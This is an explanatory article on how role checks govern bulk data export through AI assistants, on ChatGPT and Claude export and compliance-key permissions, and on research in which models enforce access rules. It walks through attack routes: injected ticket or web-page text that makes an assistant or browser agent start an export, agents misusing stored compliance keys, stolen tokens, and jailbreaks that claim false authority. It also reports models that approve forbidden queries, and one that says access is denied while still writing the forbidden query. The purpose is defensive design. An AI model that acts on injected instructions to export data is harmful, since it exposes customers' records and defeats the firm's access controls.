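# Role-based control of bulk data export in AI assistants, and how injected instructions and stolen credentials get past it

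## What a role check knows when an assistant asks for an export

Many companies connect AI assistants to their customer records, support tickets, shared files or stored conversations. An employee types a request in ordinary language, and the assistant fetches the records it needs to answer. The assistant can also use this connection for a bulk export, which takes many records or conversations out of a system in one operation or a rapid series. Firms export data for routine reasons, such as a yearly analysis or a move to another supplier. But a single export that reaches the wrong person can expose every customer's data, so systems usually allow bulk exports only for certain roles, such as owner or manager.

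A role check looks at the account behind a request. If the account belongs to a manager, and managers may export, the system releases the data. When people clicked an export button themselves, the account was a fairly reliable sign of who wanted the export. It is less reliable with an assistant. The request comes from the manager's account whether the manager wanted the export, the assistant's language model followed an instruction in a document it had just read, or a thief used the manager's stolen login.

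### Roles, attributes and the permission decision

Role-based access control (RBAC) began with the multi-user computer systems of the 1970s. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave it a formal definition with four sets: users, roles, permissions and sessions. One relation, PA, assigns permissions to roles, and another assigns users to roles. A user opens a session and activates some or all of the roles they hold. The session *s* then has every permission that belongs to at least one active role:

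permissions(*s*) = { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA for some *r* in roles(*s*) }

Each session belongs to one user, and that link stays fixed for as long as the session lasts.

Designers can make permissions in this model as coarse or as fine as they like. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of accounting software in which a role may credit an account but not debit it. A firm can likewise let a role view a customer record but not export the whole set. However, the model is not meant to control sequences of operations, so a role that may view customer records can view them one after another without limit. This gap mattered less when a person had to open each record by hand. An assistant can work through a long list in minutes, so permission to view single records can amount to permission to export them all unless some other control limits the number viewed.

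Attribute-based access control (ABAC) can base the decision on more than the user's role. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) is the standard description, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under ABAC, a rule computes each permission from the requested action, attributes of the user and the data, and current conditions such as the hour, the user's location or the threat level. A role is one attribute of the user, so RBAC is in some ways a special case of ABAC. A hospital could, for example, require recent privacy training before anyone opens a medical record. With roles alone, it would need an extra role for staff who had done the training, then another for the next condition. Hu and colleagues note that practitioners call this growth in the number of roles "role explosion".

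Both kinds of control fit one function:

permit(user attributes, action, data, circumstances) → allow or deny

Plain RBAC reads the role from the first slot and ignores the last slot. Under any rule, the check returns the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs.

### Sessions, tokens and tool calls

The check gets the user's attributes through a session, the period after login in which a system treats every request carrying a given token or cookie as coming from the same user. *Session Management*, a chapter of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, explains that the service issues a secret to the user's software after login, usually as a browser cookie, and that possession of this secret keeps the session going.

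Such a secret is commonly a bearer token, a term that *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines for OAuth, a standard that lets one application reach a user's data in another without holding the user's password. Anyone who has the token can use it in any way that any other holder can, without proving control of a cryptographic key. The token therefore identifies an account but not who is using it. NIST forbids services from treating an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, because the token may stay valid long after the user has left.

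A tool call is the step between the chat window and the data. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides it into five stages. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of a support ticket.

1. The application sends the manager's message to the model, together with descriptions of the tools on offer, perhaps one that fetches a ticket and one that exports customer records.
2. The model replies with a tool call: the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with.
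3. The application runs the corresponding code.
4. The application sends the result, here the text of the ticket, back to the model.
5. The model writes its answer, or produces another tool call.

The model only produces text. The application executes the call against the database with credentials it holds, and those credentials are the same whatever led the model to produce the call. The fourth stage also matters for security because it puts a stranger's words in the same stream of text as the manager's question.

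### How text in a ticket becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as material for its task but follows as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which words typed into a web form run as a database command (Willison 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). An injection is indirect when the attacker has no access to the assistant, so plants the text in a document, ticket, email or web page that the assistant will later read.

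In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that the comparison with SQL is misleading in one respect. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing user input to the database separately from the command, so the database engine cannot run it as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from a single sequence that can mix text from the developer, the user and strangers. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can lower the success rate of such attacks by training models to favor the user's instructions or by marking outside text as data, but David C thinks it quite possible that no measure will ever bring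 it to zero.

Injection success rates vary widely between models. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models with injected text that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The twelve cheaper models, suited to high-volume work, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the fifteen flagship models. One flagship never attempted it. Wording made a large difference for GLM-4.7, which attempted the action in 28% of trials after a crude injection and in all of them after one fitted to the task. The test counted attempts in a sandbox where nothing could leak. In a working product, the outcome would depend on what the software did with the call.

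### Four places for the check

A developer can write in the system prompt (the standing text that an application places before every conversation) that only managers may export data. To get past this rule, an attacker needs to control some text that the model reads and find wording that works. The attacker could be a support worker who types a persuasive message. OWASP, a non-profit for software security, tells developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to delegate authorization to the model, because such checks need to be deterministic and auditable.

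A second design gives the export tool an argument for the caller's role, and program code refuses the call unless that argument is "manager". The code runs on every call, but the model fills in the argument. An attacker therefore needs control over the same text as before, and that text now has to change only one word of the tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes this as a general fault in which an attribute-based decision can end up resting on "attributes produced by the very model it governs". Checking the format of the call does not help, because a false role can be correctly formatted.

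Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three common developer tools: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools a model may use, but by default, none of them checks the values in each call against an independent policy before running it. The defaults therefore control whether a model can use an export tool, but not whether a particular export is authorized.

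The check can also run in server code that looks up the user's role from the authenticated session. No wording can then change a support worker's role to manager, because the role comes from server records that the model can't edit. An attacker has to get the request into a session that already has permission to export. They can steal a manager's token, or they can plant text where a manager's assistant will read it, which requires no access to the firm's systems beyond the ability to file a ticket.

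Lastly, the database can enforce the rule through row-level security, which decides row by row what a database role may read or change. This protects the data even if a programmer forgot the check in the server code. To get past it, an attacker must control queries on a connection whose database role may read the rows. If the application passes on the user's identity, the attacker still needs a manager's session. But many programs connect through a service account, which is used by software instead of a person and often has broader rights than any single user. If the assistant connects through a service account that can read every table, an attacker can use injected text to read every row, even from a support worker's session.

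Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in how far a check sits from the model and the data. Near the model, a check has more information about the task but less power to stop the call. A check near the data can reliably block the call, but often the only information it has is whose credential came with the request.

### Three requests for 40,000 records

A hypothetical firm has 40,000 customer records. Managers may export them, while support staff may only view one record at a time. The firm's server code checks each user's role, which it reads from the authenticated session, and the code has no bugs. Three requests arrive on different days.

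An export request under a manager's credentials can start in different ways. The manager may ask the assistant to export the records. The manager may ask only for a summary of a support ticket, but the ticket contains an instruction to export the records, and the model follows it. Or a thief who has copied the manager's token may ask for the export.

| | Manager asks | Ticket contains the instruction | Thief asks |
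|---|---|---|---|
| Account behind the session | Manager's | Manager's | Manager's |
| Role | Manager | Manager | Manager |
| Action | Export | Export | Export |
| Data | 40,000 records | 40,000 records | 40,000 records |
| **Answer of the role check** | **Allow** | **Allow** | **Allow** |
| Device and network | Manager's | Manager's | Usually the thief's |
| Source of the instruction | User's message | Ticket text | User's message, as far as the system can tell |

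The role check receives only the first four rows, which are identical across the columns. Since permit is a function, it must return the same answer for all three requests. Better role rules, a better model of roles or more careful code cannot change this, because the check never receives the facts that distinguish the requests. If the firm takes the export permission away from managers, it stops the thief and the ticket, but also the manager who needed the data.

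The check is still useful, because the export would have failed if a support worker had opened the ticket, whatever the ticket contained. It limits how many sessions an attacker can use for a bulk export, and a firm with few managers has few such sessions. The role rules still let an attacker view records one at a time in a support worker's session, but this is slower.

RBAC also offers a partial remedy. Sandhu and colleagues point out that a user with a powerful role can leave it inactive until it is needed. If the manager read tickets with only the support role active, Tuesday's request would carry only that role and fail the check. This works only if the assistant cannot activate roles itself. It would do little against Wednesday's thief, because in the basic model whoever controls the session chooses which roles are active.

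### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described a failure like Tuesday's in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. He told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it a license to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's license and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

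The compiler had the right to access the billing file, but the user who ran it did not. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own license, with no way to state which one it was using for a given file. Having the compiler refuse all files in other directories would not have worked, because users had good reasons to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, so somebody would have to keep a list and update it with each new one. The programmers then added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

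Security engineers call this arrangement ambient authority. A program names an object and an operation, and the system grants the request based on the program's identity or role. The request does not specify which authority the program is using, or for whom. Hardy's alternative was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and also authorizes its holder to write to it. To have the compiler write to the billing file under that scheme, the user would have had to give it a capability for the file, which the user did not have. A role check on a session uses ambient authority. The tool call names the customer records and the export, and the manager's role authorizes the request.

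Writers on AI agents use the term "confused deputy" in two senses, and the difference matters for exports. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses it only for cases where the user lacks a permission that the agent has. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches the salaries from a personnel database that the employee is not allowed to open. Checking the employee's own permissions prevents this. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term for any case where injected content makes an agent use its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal.

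Tuesday's export is a confused deputy problem only in the broader sense. The manager has the right to export, so the formal condition fails and a check of the manager's permissions passes. The ticket's author lacks that right, but the check's inputs don't identify the author. Strictly limiting the assistant to each user's own permissions therefore solves the salary problem but not the ticket problem. Wednesday's theft involves no confused deputy in either sense because the thief uses the manager's authority directly, and *Delegation Without Trust* accordingly lists token theft as a separate threat.

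### Getting the data out

Permission to export does not by itself give an outsider the records. After Tuesday's call, the 40,000 records may be in a file in the manager's account or in the assistant's working text, and whoever wrote the ticket still does not have them. Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an assistant that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The firm's assistant meets the first condition through the customer records and the second through the tickets.

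An exfiltration channel is any route by which data that an assistant has read can reach an outsider. An email tool is an obvious one, but Willison points out that an assistant can also leak data by loading an image or offering the user a link, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. Vendors have usually repaired reported flaws by closing the channel, which leaves the model as open to injected instructions as before. That repair is reasonable for a single product with a known set of tools, but it is much less dependable once customers add their own, since any new tool may reopen a route.

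None of this restrains the thief. Whoever presents the token receives the reply, so the export delivers the records without any further channel.

### Inputs that separate the requests

The last two rows of the table do differ between the columns. If the firm adds the device and network to the circumstances in the permit function, Wednesday's request stands out, as long as the thief uses another machine. NIST describes a stronger check, in which the user's device proves that it holds a secret key instead of just presenting a token, so a copied token is of little use elsewhere. The server has to make this check where the user's own connection arrives, because further inside the firm's systems every request may appear to come from the assistant's server.

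Tuesday's request passes all of these tests because it comes from the manager's device, over the manager's connection, in a session the manager opened properly. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about tokens bound to a key, which are harder to reuse if stolen but do not prove that the model chose the tool for a purpose anyone approved.

If the rule also takes provenance as an input, a record of which source a piece of data or an instruction came from, it can allow an export that stems from the manager's message and refuse one that stems from a ticket. David C relays a simple form of the idea from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's information. The ticket's author may not export anything, so neither may an assistant that is reading the ticket. Provenance doesn't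 expose the thief, whom the device check can detect, because the thief's request arrives as a user's message in the manager's session, just like the manager's own. A firm that wants to stop both attacks therefore needs both inputs.

Reliable provenance is harder to obtain than a device key. Software outside the model has to record where each instruction came from, because injected text can alter a record that the model produces. People also often want an assistant to act on what it reads. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "triage these tickets", which states a goal but doesn't specify which operations the user has approved. An assistant can't triage tickets if a rule makes it ignore everything in them, but a narrower rule could let ticket text influence a reply or a priority label and never start a bulk export. The narrower rule would rarely block legitimate work,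 since hardly any ticket justifies exporting 40,000 records.

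## Who may export conversations from ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude store employees' conversations, which can contain anything an employee typed or uploaded, and sometimes records that the assistant fetched from other systems. Business customers can export these conversations in bulk. A person can request an export in the account settings, or a program can fetch conversations through a programming interface (API) built for compliance work, such as collecting evidence for a lawsuit. Both companies publish rules on who may do this, and they have changed several of them since 2025.

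### A member's own chats in ChatGPT Edu

ChatGPT Edu is the version for universities, and each university has a workspace with its own members and settings. As of late 2026, export is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*. A workspace owner can turn it on as the workspace default or for particular custom roles, which are sets of permissions that owners define and assign to groups. A university could allow exports only for students about to graduate. Workspaces with a data residency configuration, which fixes the region where OpenAI stores the data, cannot use export.

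Members can export only their own data. They request the export in ChatGPT's settings and may first have to verify their account by email. OpenAI can take up to seven days to prepare the file, which contains the member's conversations, the files used in them and account details. OpenAI then emails the member, who must be signed in to the account they used for the request to download the file.

The email check is a simple form of step-up authentication, which asks a logged-in user to prove their identity again before a sensitive action. A thief with a copied session cookie would pass the role check but fail the email check, unless they could also read the member's email. The message that the file is ready may alert the real member to an export they never requested. But OpenAI describes the email check as something a member may encounter, so a university cannot count on it for every export.

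### How several roles combine

A member can hold several custom roles. In December 2025, OpenAI's *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* stated that a member's permissions are the union of all assigned roles, and that an Allow in one role overrides a Deny in another.

That rule still holds in late 2026, with a little more detail. Under OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, an ordinary role can set a permission to On, Off or Default, although some permissions have only the first two settings. For a role *r* and a permission *p*:

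- grant(*r*, *p*) = yes, if the role's setting is On
- grant(*r*, *p*) = no, if the setting is Off
- grant(*r*, *p*) = the workspace setting, if the setting is Default

A member has the permission if grant(*r*, *p*) is yes for at least one of their roles.

Suppose a doctoral student also teaches. The student role has data export set to Off, and the teaching role has it set to On. The student can export, because one role grants the permission. If the university decides that students shouldn't export, it can't enforce this through the student role, which is already Off. An owner has to either move the student out of the teaching group or turn export off in every other role that grants it, which also affects teachers who are not students.

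OpenAI's advice on Default has been less consistent. Its *Configure Custom Roles for District Rollout* (2026), published in May for school districts, told administrators that custom roles do not inherit the workspace settings. Under the later rule, a role set to Default does inherit them, so it allows exports if the workspace settings do. Owners who set up their roles under the earlier advice should check what their members can do.

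A Lockdown Mode role restricts features that use the network, such as web search and agent mode, even if another role allows them. OpenAI does not list data export among the affected features.

### Compliance access to everyone's ChatGPT messages

Custom roles control features. OpenAI's *Managing members, workspace roles, and seats in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists four built-in roles for administration: member, analytics viewer, admin and owner. The built-in roles determine who can open the second route, the Compliance Platform, which supplies logs and conversation messages to a customer's legal and security software.

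That software connects with an Admin key, a secret that works for one workspace. Owners and admins can both create keys, but OpenAI lets only owners give a key access to conversation messages or broad compliance data. Admins can grant access to individual log categories, such as sign-ins. A custom role cannot remove this limit, because it gives no right to create Admin keys.

ChatGPT users can lock a chat with a PIN, but the Compliance Platform still includes its messages. The PIN controls access inside ChatGPT, while compliance software fetches messages by another path that has no PIN check. Locking a chat can therefore hide it from someone at the user's desk, but not from anyone who holds a suitable Compliance Platform key.

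OpenAI introduced the current system for conversation logs on March 5, 2026 and removed the old one on June 5. The new system keeps logs for 30 days, so customers who need messages for longer have to download them continuously and store them elsewhere. A stolen key therefore gives access to about a month of messages on the platform, but the customer's own archive may go back years, and its protection depends on the customer's access rules.

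Owners can also create a more powerful key than they intended. OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* warns that an owner's new key can default to all permissions and no expiry date. An owner who wants a key for usage statistics and accepts these defaults may create one that can also read conversations. OpenAI recommends selecting only the necessary permissions and setting an expiry date.

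### Exports from Claude

Anthropic has loosened its export rules for business customers. In mid-2025, *How can I export my Claude data?* limited exports to individual users and Primary Owners of the Team and Enterprise plans. The late-2026 rules in *Export your Claude data* also let ordinary members of those plans export their own chats once an owner turns the setting on. These exports leave out the contents of files the members uploaded.

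Each organization has exactly one Primary Owner, who holds the highest built-in role and can export all of the organization's data. According to Anthropic's *Export your organization's data*, Anthropic emails a download link that expires after 24 hours and works only for someone signed in to the account. The export does not include content that users deleted before the request.

Owners, the next role down, can export audit logs. Anthropic limits these logs to the past 180 days and omits chat titles and contents. The following table covers the Enterprise plan.

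| Role | Own chats | Whole organization's chats, by export button | Audit logs | Compliance key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User or Admin | If an owner allows it | No | No | No |
| Owner | If an owner allows it | No | Yes | For their own organization |
| Primary Owner | As part of the organization's export | Yes | Yes | For every linked organization |
| Custom role that can manage Privacy | If an owner allows it | Anthropic's help pages conflict | Not among the listed rights | No |

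Anthropic's documentation conflicts on whether members with custom roles, which exist only on the Enterprise plan, can export an organization's chats. The custom-roles page divides administration into areas such as Billing and Privacy, and a role can have no access to an area, view it or manage it. Managing Privacy includes running data exports. But the organization-export page still restricts exports to Primary Owners, as does the table of built-in roles, which does not cover members with custom roles. The custom-roles page is newer, so until a firm has tested this, it should assume that anyone who can manage Privacy can export the organization's chats.

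Custom roles in Claude grant access to whole areas, so a firm that wants an employee to set retention periods must also let them export data, because both fall under Privacy. Managers of another area, Identity & Access, can edit roles, including their own, and Anthropic warns that they can expand their access this way. They could therefore give themselves permission to manage Privacy. A second, stricter role would not prevent this because custom roles in Claude, as in ChatGPT, only add permissions.

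Since July 2025, Claude's audit log has recorded the start and completion of each organization export, and log entries can include the network address and device. A firm can use these details to recognize an export from a thief's machine, but only once the export has begun.

### What a Claude compliance key opens

The Compliance API is Claude's counterpart to OpenAI's Compliance Platform. Only the Primary Owner can turn it on, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. After that, Owners can create keys for their own organization.

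Each key has one or more scopes, which define what it can do. Anthropic's *Set up the Compliance API* lists four:

- reading the activity feed, a record of who did what and when
- reading user data, including chats, files and projects
- deleting user data
- reading data about the organization, such as its roles and settings

A key's scopes are fixed when it is created. Anthropic recommends separate keys for reading and deleting, so that someone who steals a reading key cannot delete anything. The keys do not expire on their own.

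An Owner can't use the button that exports the organization's chats, but once the API is on, any Owner can create a key that reads them. This means every Owner, not only the Primary Owner, can take out all the organization's chats.

Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says the key can retrieve transcripts from Cowork and Claude Code, Anthropic's products for office tasks and programming, as well as chats. These transcripts include the results of tool calls, each cut to 10,000 bytes by default. If Claude looked up a customer record during a session, the transcript may contain a copy of it. Any restrictions the customer database places on who can view the record do not apply to that copy.

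### Why 600 requests a minute is not a volume limit

Anthropic's *Handle Compliance API errors* sets a limit of 600 requests a minute, which all the keys under one parent organization share. Customers can ask for a higher limit. This may look like protection against mass export, but one request can return a whole chat. By default, the API sends every message in the chat in a single response, as described in Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*. At one chat per request, the limit allows

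600 × 60 = 36,000 chats an hour.

A program also has to find out which chats exist. Anthropic's *List chats* allows up to 1,000 entries per request, so listing 36,000 chats takes only 36 requests, or less than four seconds' worth of the limit. Copying *N* chats therefore takes about

(*N* + *N*/1,000) / 600 minutes.

For 40,000 chats, this comes to 67 minutes, and for a million, about 28 hours. Attached files would add time because each needs its own request.

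The limit restricts how fast chats can be exported, but not how many in total. A volume limit of 500 chats a day would stretch the same million chats over more than five years, but it would also obstruct legitimate compliance software, which often needs a complete copy. Anthropic recommends listing chats across the whole organization for this purpose. After the first copy, such software needs only new or changed chats, so a key that suddenly reads the entire history again is suspicious, and a firm could set an alert for it.

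### Injected text and the logged-in browser

Neither company describes its export button or compliance API as a tool that the chat model can call. Injected text cannot add an export tool to the model's list, so it cannot directly trigger these exports in an ordinary chat. A malicious support ticket might make the assistant misuse another connected tool, but it cannot make the assistant request the organization's chat history, even if the user is a Primary Owner and the model follows every injected instruction.

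A browser agent, such as the Claude in Chrome extension, can act on web pages in the user's logged-in session. It can therefore potentially use any button that the user can, including the export button, although nobody defined an export tool for it. An instruction hidden on a web page could then lead to an export that passes the role check, unless the agent refuses or asks the user first.

The export would still go to the user's account, so an attacker would also need a way to get the data out. The agent might have to return days later for the file in ChatGPT Edu. Email verification would help less if the user's mailbox were open in the same browser.

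Firms can keep browser agents away from accounts that can export conversations. In ChatGPT, they can restrict agent mode with a Lockdown Mode role. In Claude, they can withhold Claude in Chrome with a custom role, but custom roles do not affect people with built-in roles, including the Primary Owner. Anthropic allows the Primary Owner to be a service account, so a firm could reserve that account for administration and never run an agent in a browser signed in to it.

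If someone stores a compliance key on a computer where a programming agent can run commands, injected text may be able to make the agent use the key to export conversations, without needing a browser or an export button.

### What a thief gets

How much data a thief can get from a stolen account depends heavily on the account's role. With an ordinary member's account, a thief can read that member's chats and perhaps export them. In ChatGPT, an owner's personal export contains only the owner's data, but an owner can also create a key that gives access to everyone's recent messages, including locked chats.

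Such a key can keep working after the firm recovers a stolen account. OpenAI lists three events that stop a key before it expires, and a password change is not one of them: someone revokes the key, its creator loses the necessary workspace access, or the creator's account becomes inactive. After an owner's account is compromised, a firm therefore needs to reset the password and review the workspace's keys. It should also check for new owners, because any owner can invite others.

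An attacker who took over a Claude Primary Owner's session could request the organization's export, but would also need the 24-hour link that Anthropic sends by email. Anthropic's instructions for the compliance API include no email step. The Primary Owner turns on the API and creates a key in the settings, where Claude displays the secret. The emailed link is a useful safeguard for the export button, but it does not protect the chats from someone who can create a key.

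A compliance key is a bearer token that works without a login, so if one is stolen, only its scopes limit what the thief can do. Anthropic advises customers to delete a leaked key immediately, which blocks its next request, and then search the activity feed for what the thief accessed. The feed goes back up to six years, so a firm can investigate an old leak, but it can't get the copied chats back.

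IBM (2026) reported that infostealer malware, which copies saved logins from infected computers, exposed over 300,000 ChatGPT credentials in 2025. This is good evidence that assistant logins are exposed to ordinary password theft. IBM's announcement does not state how many of the credentials still worked, how many belonged to business workspaces, whether any belonged to owners, how many accounts thieves entered, or whether they exported anything. Evidence of an actual mass export involves a different kind of credential, the tokens that thieves took from the Drift chatbot's integrations in 2025.

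## Experiments in which the model itself enforces the role rules

The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude enforce their export rules in their own software, without involving the chat model. A developer who connects an assistant to a company database can instead give the model the role rules as text and rely on it to refuse requests that break them. OWASP advises against this. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often a model gets such decisions wrong, and some have tried to build the rules into the model itself.

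### Database questions under four roles

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) studied text-to-SQL systems, which turn a plain-language question into a database query. They gave four roles to every database in two public question collections, Spider and BIRD. Role 1 can read everything. Role 2 can read only some tables. Role 3 can read all tables but only certain columns, as when a firm hides identifiers or financial figures. Role 4 can read little beyond a few non-sensitive tables. This produced about 19,600 test queries on 153 Spider databases and about 35,800 on 80 BIRD databases.

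A query *y* complies with the policy for user *u* if

tables(*y*) ⊆ *T*(*u*), and columns(*y*, *t*) ⊆ *C*(*u*, *t*) for every table *t* in *y*

where *T*(*u*) is the set of tables the user may read and *C*(*u*, *t*) the set of columns they may read in table *t*. The system should permit a question if a compliant query can answer it, and otherwise refuse. An ordinary program applied this rule to produce the answer key.

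In one example, a user who is allowed to see the names of employees and departments but not salaries asks for average salaries. Any query that answers the question has to read the salary column, so the correct decision is to refuse. A model that received the policy and the question in a single prompt wrote a query that read the salaries anyway. Klisura and colleagues then split the work. One model wrote the query without seeing the policy, and a verifier, also a language model, compared the finished query with the policy. The verifier detected the salary column and refused the request.

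They ran both designs on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They also fine-tuned Llama and Mistral, training them further on examples of correct decisions. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error into one number and equals 1 for a perfect system. When the prompts contained no worked examples, the verifier improved the results of all four models. On Spider, it raised GPT-4o-mini from 0.80 to 0.88 and Mistral from 0.60 to 0.87. But with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored lower with the verifier (0.78) than without it (0.83). Fine-tuned Mistral had the best score on Spider, 0.93, but scored only 0.66 on BIRD, which was not in its training data.

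Longer policies caused more errors. The table gives results for BIRD, with GPT-4o-mini in the two prompted designs and Mistral as the fine-tuned model.

| Average policy length | Single prompt: wrongly permitted | Single prompt: wrongly refused | Verifier: wrongly permitted | Verifier: wrongly refused | Fine-tuned: wrongly permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 characters | 12.8% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
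| 8,000 characters | 22.8% | 11.8% | 17.3% | 5.7% | 20.0% |
| 22,700 characters | 19.2% | 31.3% | 33.0% | 2.6% | 40.0% |

Klisura and colleagues publish the wrongly permitted rates. The wrongly refused rates are calculated from their recall scores, assuming that recall measures how often the model permits queries it should permit. The paper describes recall as a measure of refusal, but the scores are consistent with the wrongly permitted rates only if recall measures permission. The fine-tuned model's figures are inconsistent under either interpretation, so the table omits its wrongly refused rate.

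The verifier was the safest design for short policies, but it approved too many requests when policies were long. The single prompt refused almost a third of the legitimate questions. A large company's policy is more likely to resemble those in the last row than those in the first.

Mistral sometimes wrote that access was denied but included the forbidden query anyway, which would leak data if the surrounding software ran any query it found in the reply. Models also made up column names that resembled real ones, so the query no longer matched the names in the policy.

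All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. A more lasting objection is that the firm doesn't need to depend on the model for protection, because the policies in these tests consist of GRANT statements, which the PostgreSQL database can enforce by itself. If the assistant had connected under the user's own database role, the salary query would have failed whatever the model wrote. A model that understands the policy is still useful, because it can explain a refusal or avoid proposing a query that will fail.

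The rules also cover only tables and columns. A user allowed to read the customer table can read all 40,000 rows, so a model could score perfectly on this test and still approve a bulk export.

### Training the rules into a model

The best argument for training the model to enforce permissions is that database grants can't protect all the information an assistant can reveal. A model fine-tuned on company documents may hold confidential facts in its weights. A retrieved memo may mix facts meant for different departments in one paragraph, where column-level grants can't separate them.

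In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to enforce role rules. They invented organizations with 20 roles and labeled each request with the lowest role allowed to make it. They then turned each request into four training examples, each with a different user. The model should answer a user with the lowest permitted role or that role's direct superior, and refuse a subordinate or someone whose role doesn't exist in the organization. When the model is in use, a script puts the user's role in front of each request. They trained small text classifiers and larger language models to approve or deny requests, and also trained language models to answer or refuse directly.

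The most accurate systems made the right decision about 90% of the time on each of two datasets, but they granted 19% and 25% of the requests they should have refused. Nearly all the systems easily recognized invented roles. They had more trouble with real employees who asked for something outside their role. Even the best systems refused these requests only 82% of the time on one dataset and 75% on the other. These failures matter more in practice because an insider normally has a real role.

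Almheiri and colleagues also tested requests that began with a false claim of authority, such as being the chief executive. A small Llama model resisted 70% of these requests before it was trained on similar attacks and 87% afterwards. The researchers did not test the method on retrieved documents or on roles that change after training. By contrast, a role stored on a server can change without retraining.

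Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, trained models to write out the permission decision before answering. Software attaches permission labels to the user, the available tools and any retrieved text. The model then writes three steps: the labels that the request requires, the labels that the user holds, and whether the user's labels cover the required ones. If *X* is the input, *T* the written steps and *Y* the answer, the model generates them with probability

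P(*Y*, *T* | *X*) = P(*T* | *X*) · P(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

so the answer depends on the decision that the model has just written.

Three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters rejected nearly 100% of unauthorized requests across five datasets. When the user had permission, the models chose the correct phone action about 95% of the time. The attacks were jailbreaks, in which a user rewords a forbidden request to get around a refusal, for example by appealing to expert authority or demanding an unusual writing style. They succeeded at most 0.3% of the time for users with the wrong labels. Against the smallest model, however, users with only a public label succeeded in up to 9% of attempts.

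Li and colleagues tested whether the written steps control the answer by inserting false statements into them. When they inserted a statement that an authorized user lacked permission, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%. This is good evidence that the steps matter, but it also suggests that an attacker who can make the model write a false approval may get the data. The reported interventions only pushed the model toward refusal, so they do not measure that risk.

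### Steering a model's activations

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Another approach keeps the weights fixed and changes the activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer while it processes a text. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces recognizably different activations under different permissions. For each permission, they averaged the activations from sample questions and called the average an anchor.

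When a user asks a question, software measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that user's permission. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software changes the activation *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + α(*c* − *h*) − β Σ(*cⱼ* − *h*)

Here *c* is the anchor for the user's permission, and the sum runs over the anchors *cⱼ* for permissions that the user lacks. The α term moves the activation toward the user's anchor, and the β term moves it away from the others. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02 because stronger steering made the answers worse.

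The experiments tested three models on artificial questions for five company departments. The violation rate was 0.5% to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the rules were only in the prompt. This rate is based on restricted terms in the output, so it could miss a paraphrased secret. Attacks in which the user pretended to have another role succeeded about 9% of the time, compared with about 29% with rules only in the prompt. Each test was a single question, but a real user could piece together a forbidden answer over several turns.

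The method assumes that authentication is secure and that nobody steals credentials, so it would treat a thief with a manager's token as the manager, just as a role check would.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, a later paper from largely the same team, replaced the averages with a trained correction. They noticed that a change of permission moves the activations in only a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, just 13 of 3,584 dimensions account for 80% of the variation. PERMIT therefore changes only a small part of each activation:

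*h*′ = *h* + α *R*ᵀ(ψ(*Rh*) − *Rh*)

The matrix *R* picks out the directions that matter for permissions, and ψ is a small transformation trained separately for each permission. The rest of the activation stays unchanged, which helps preserve the quality of permitted answers.

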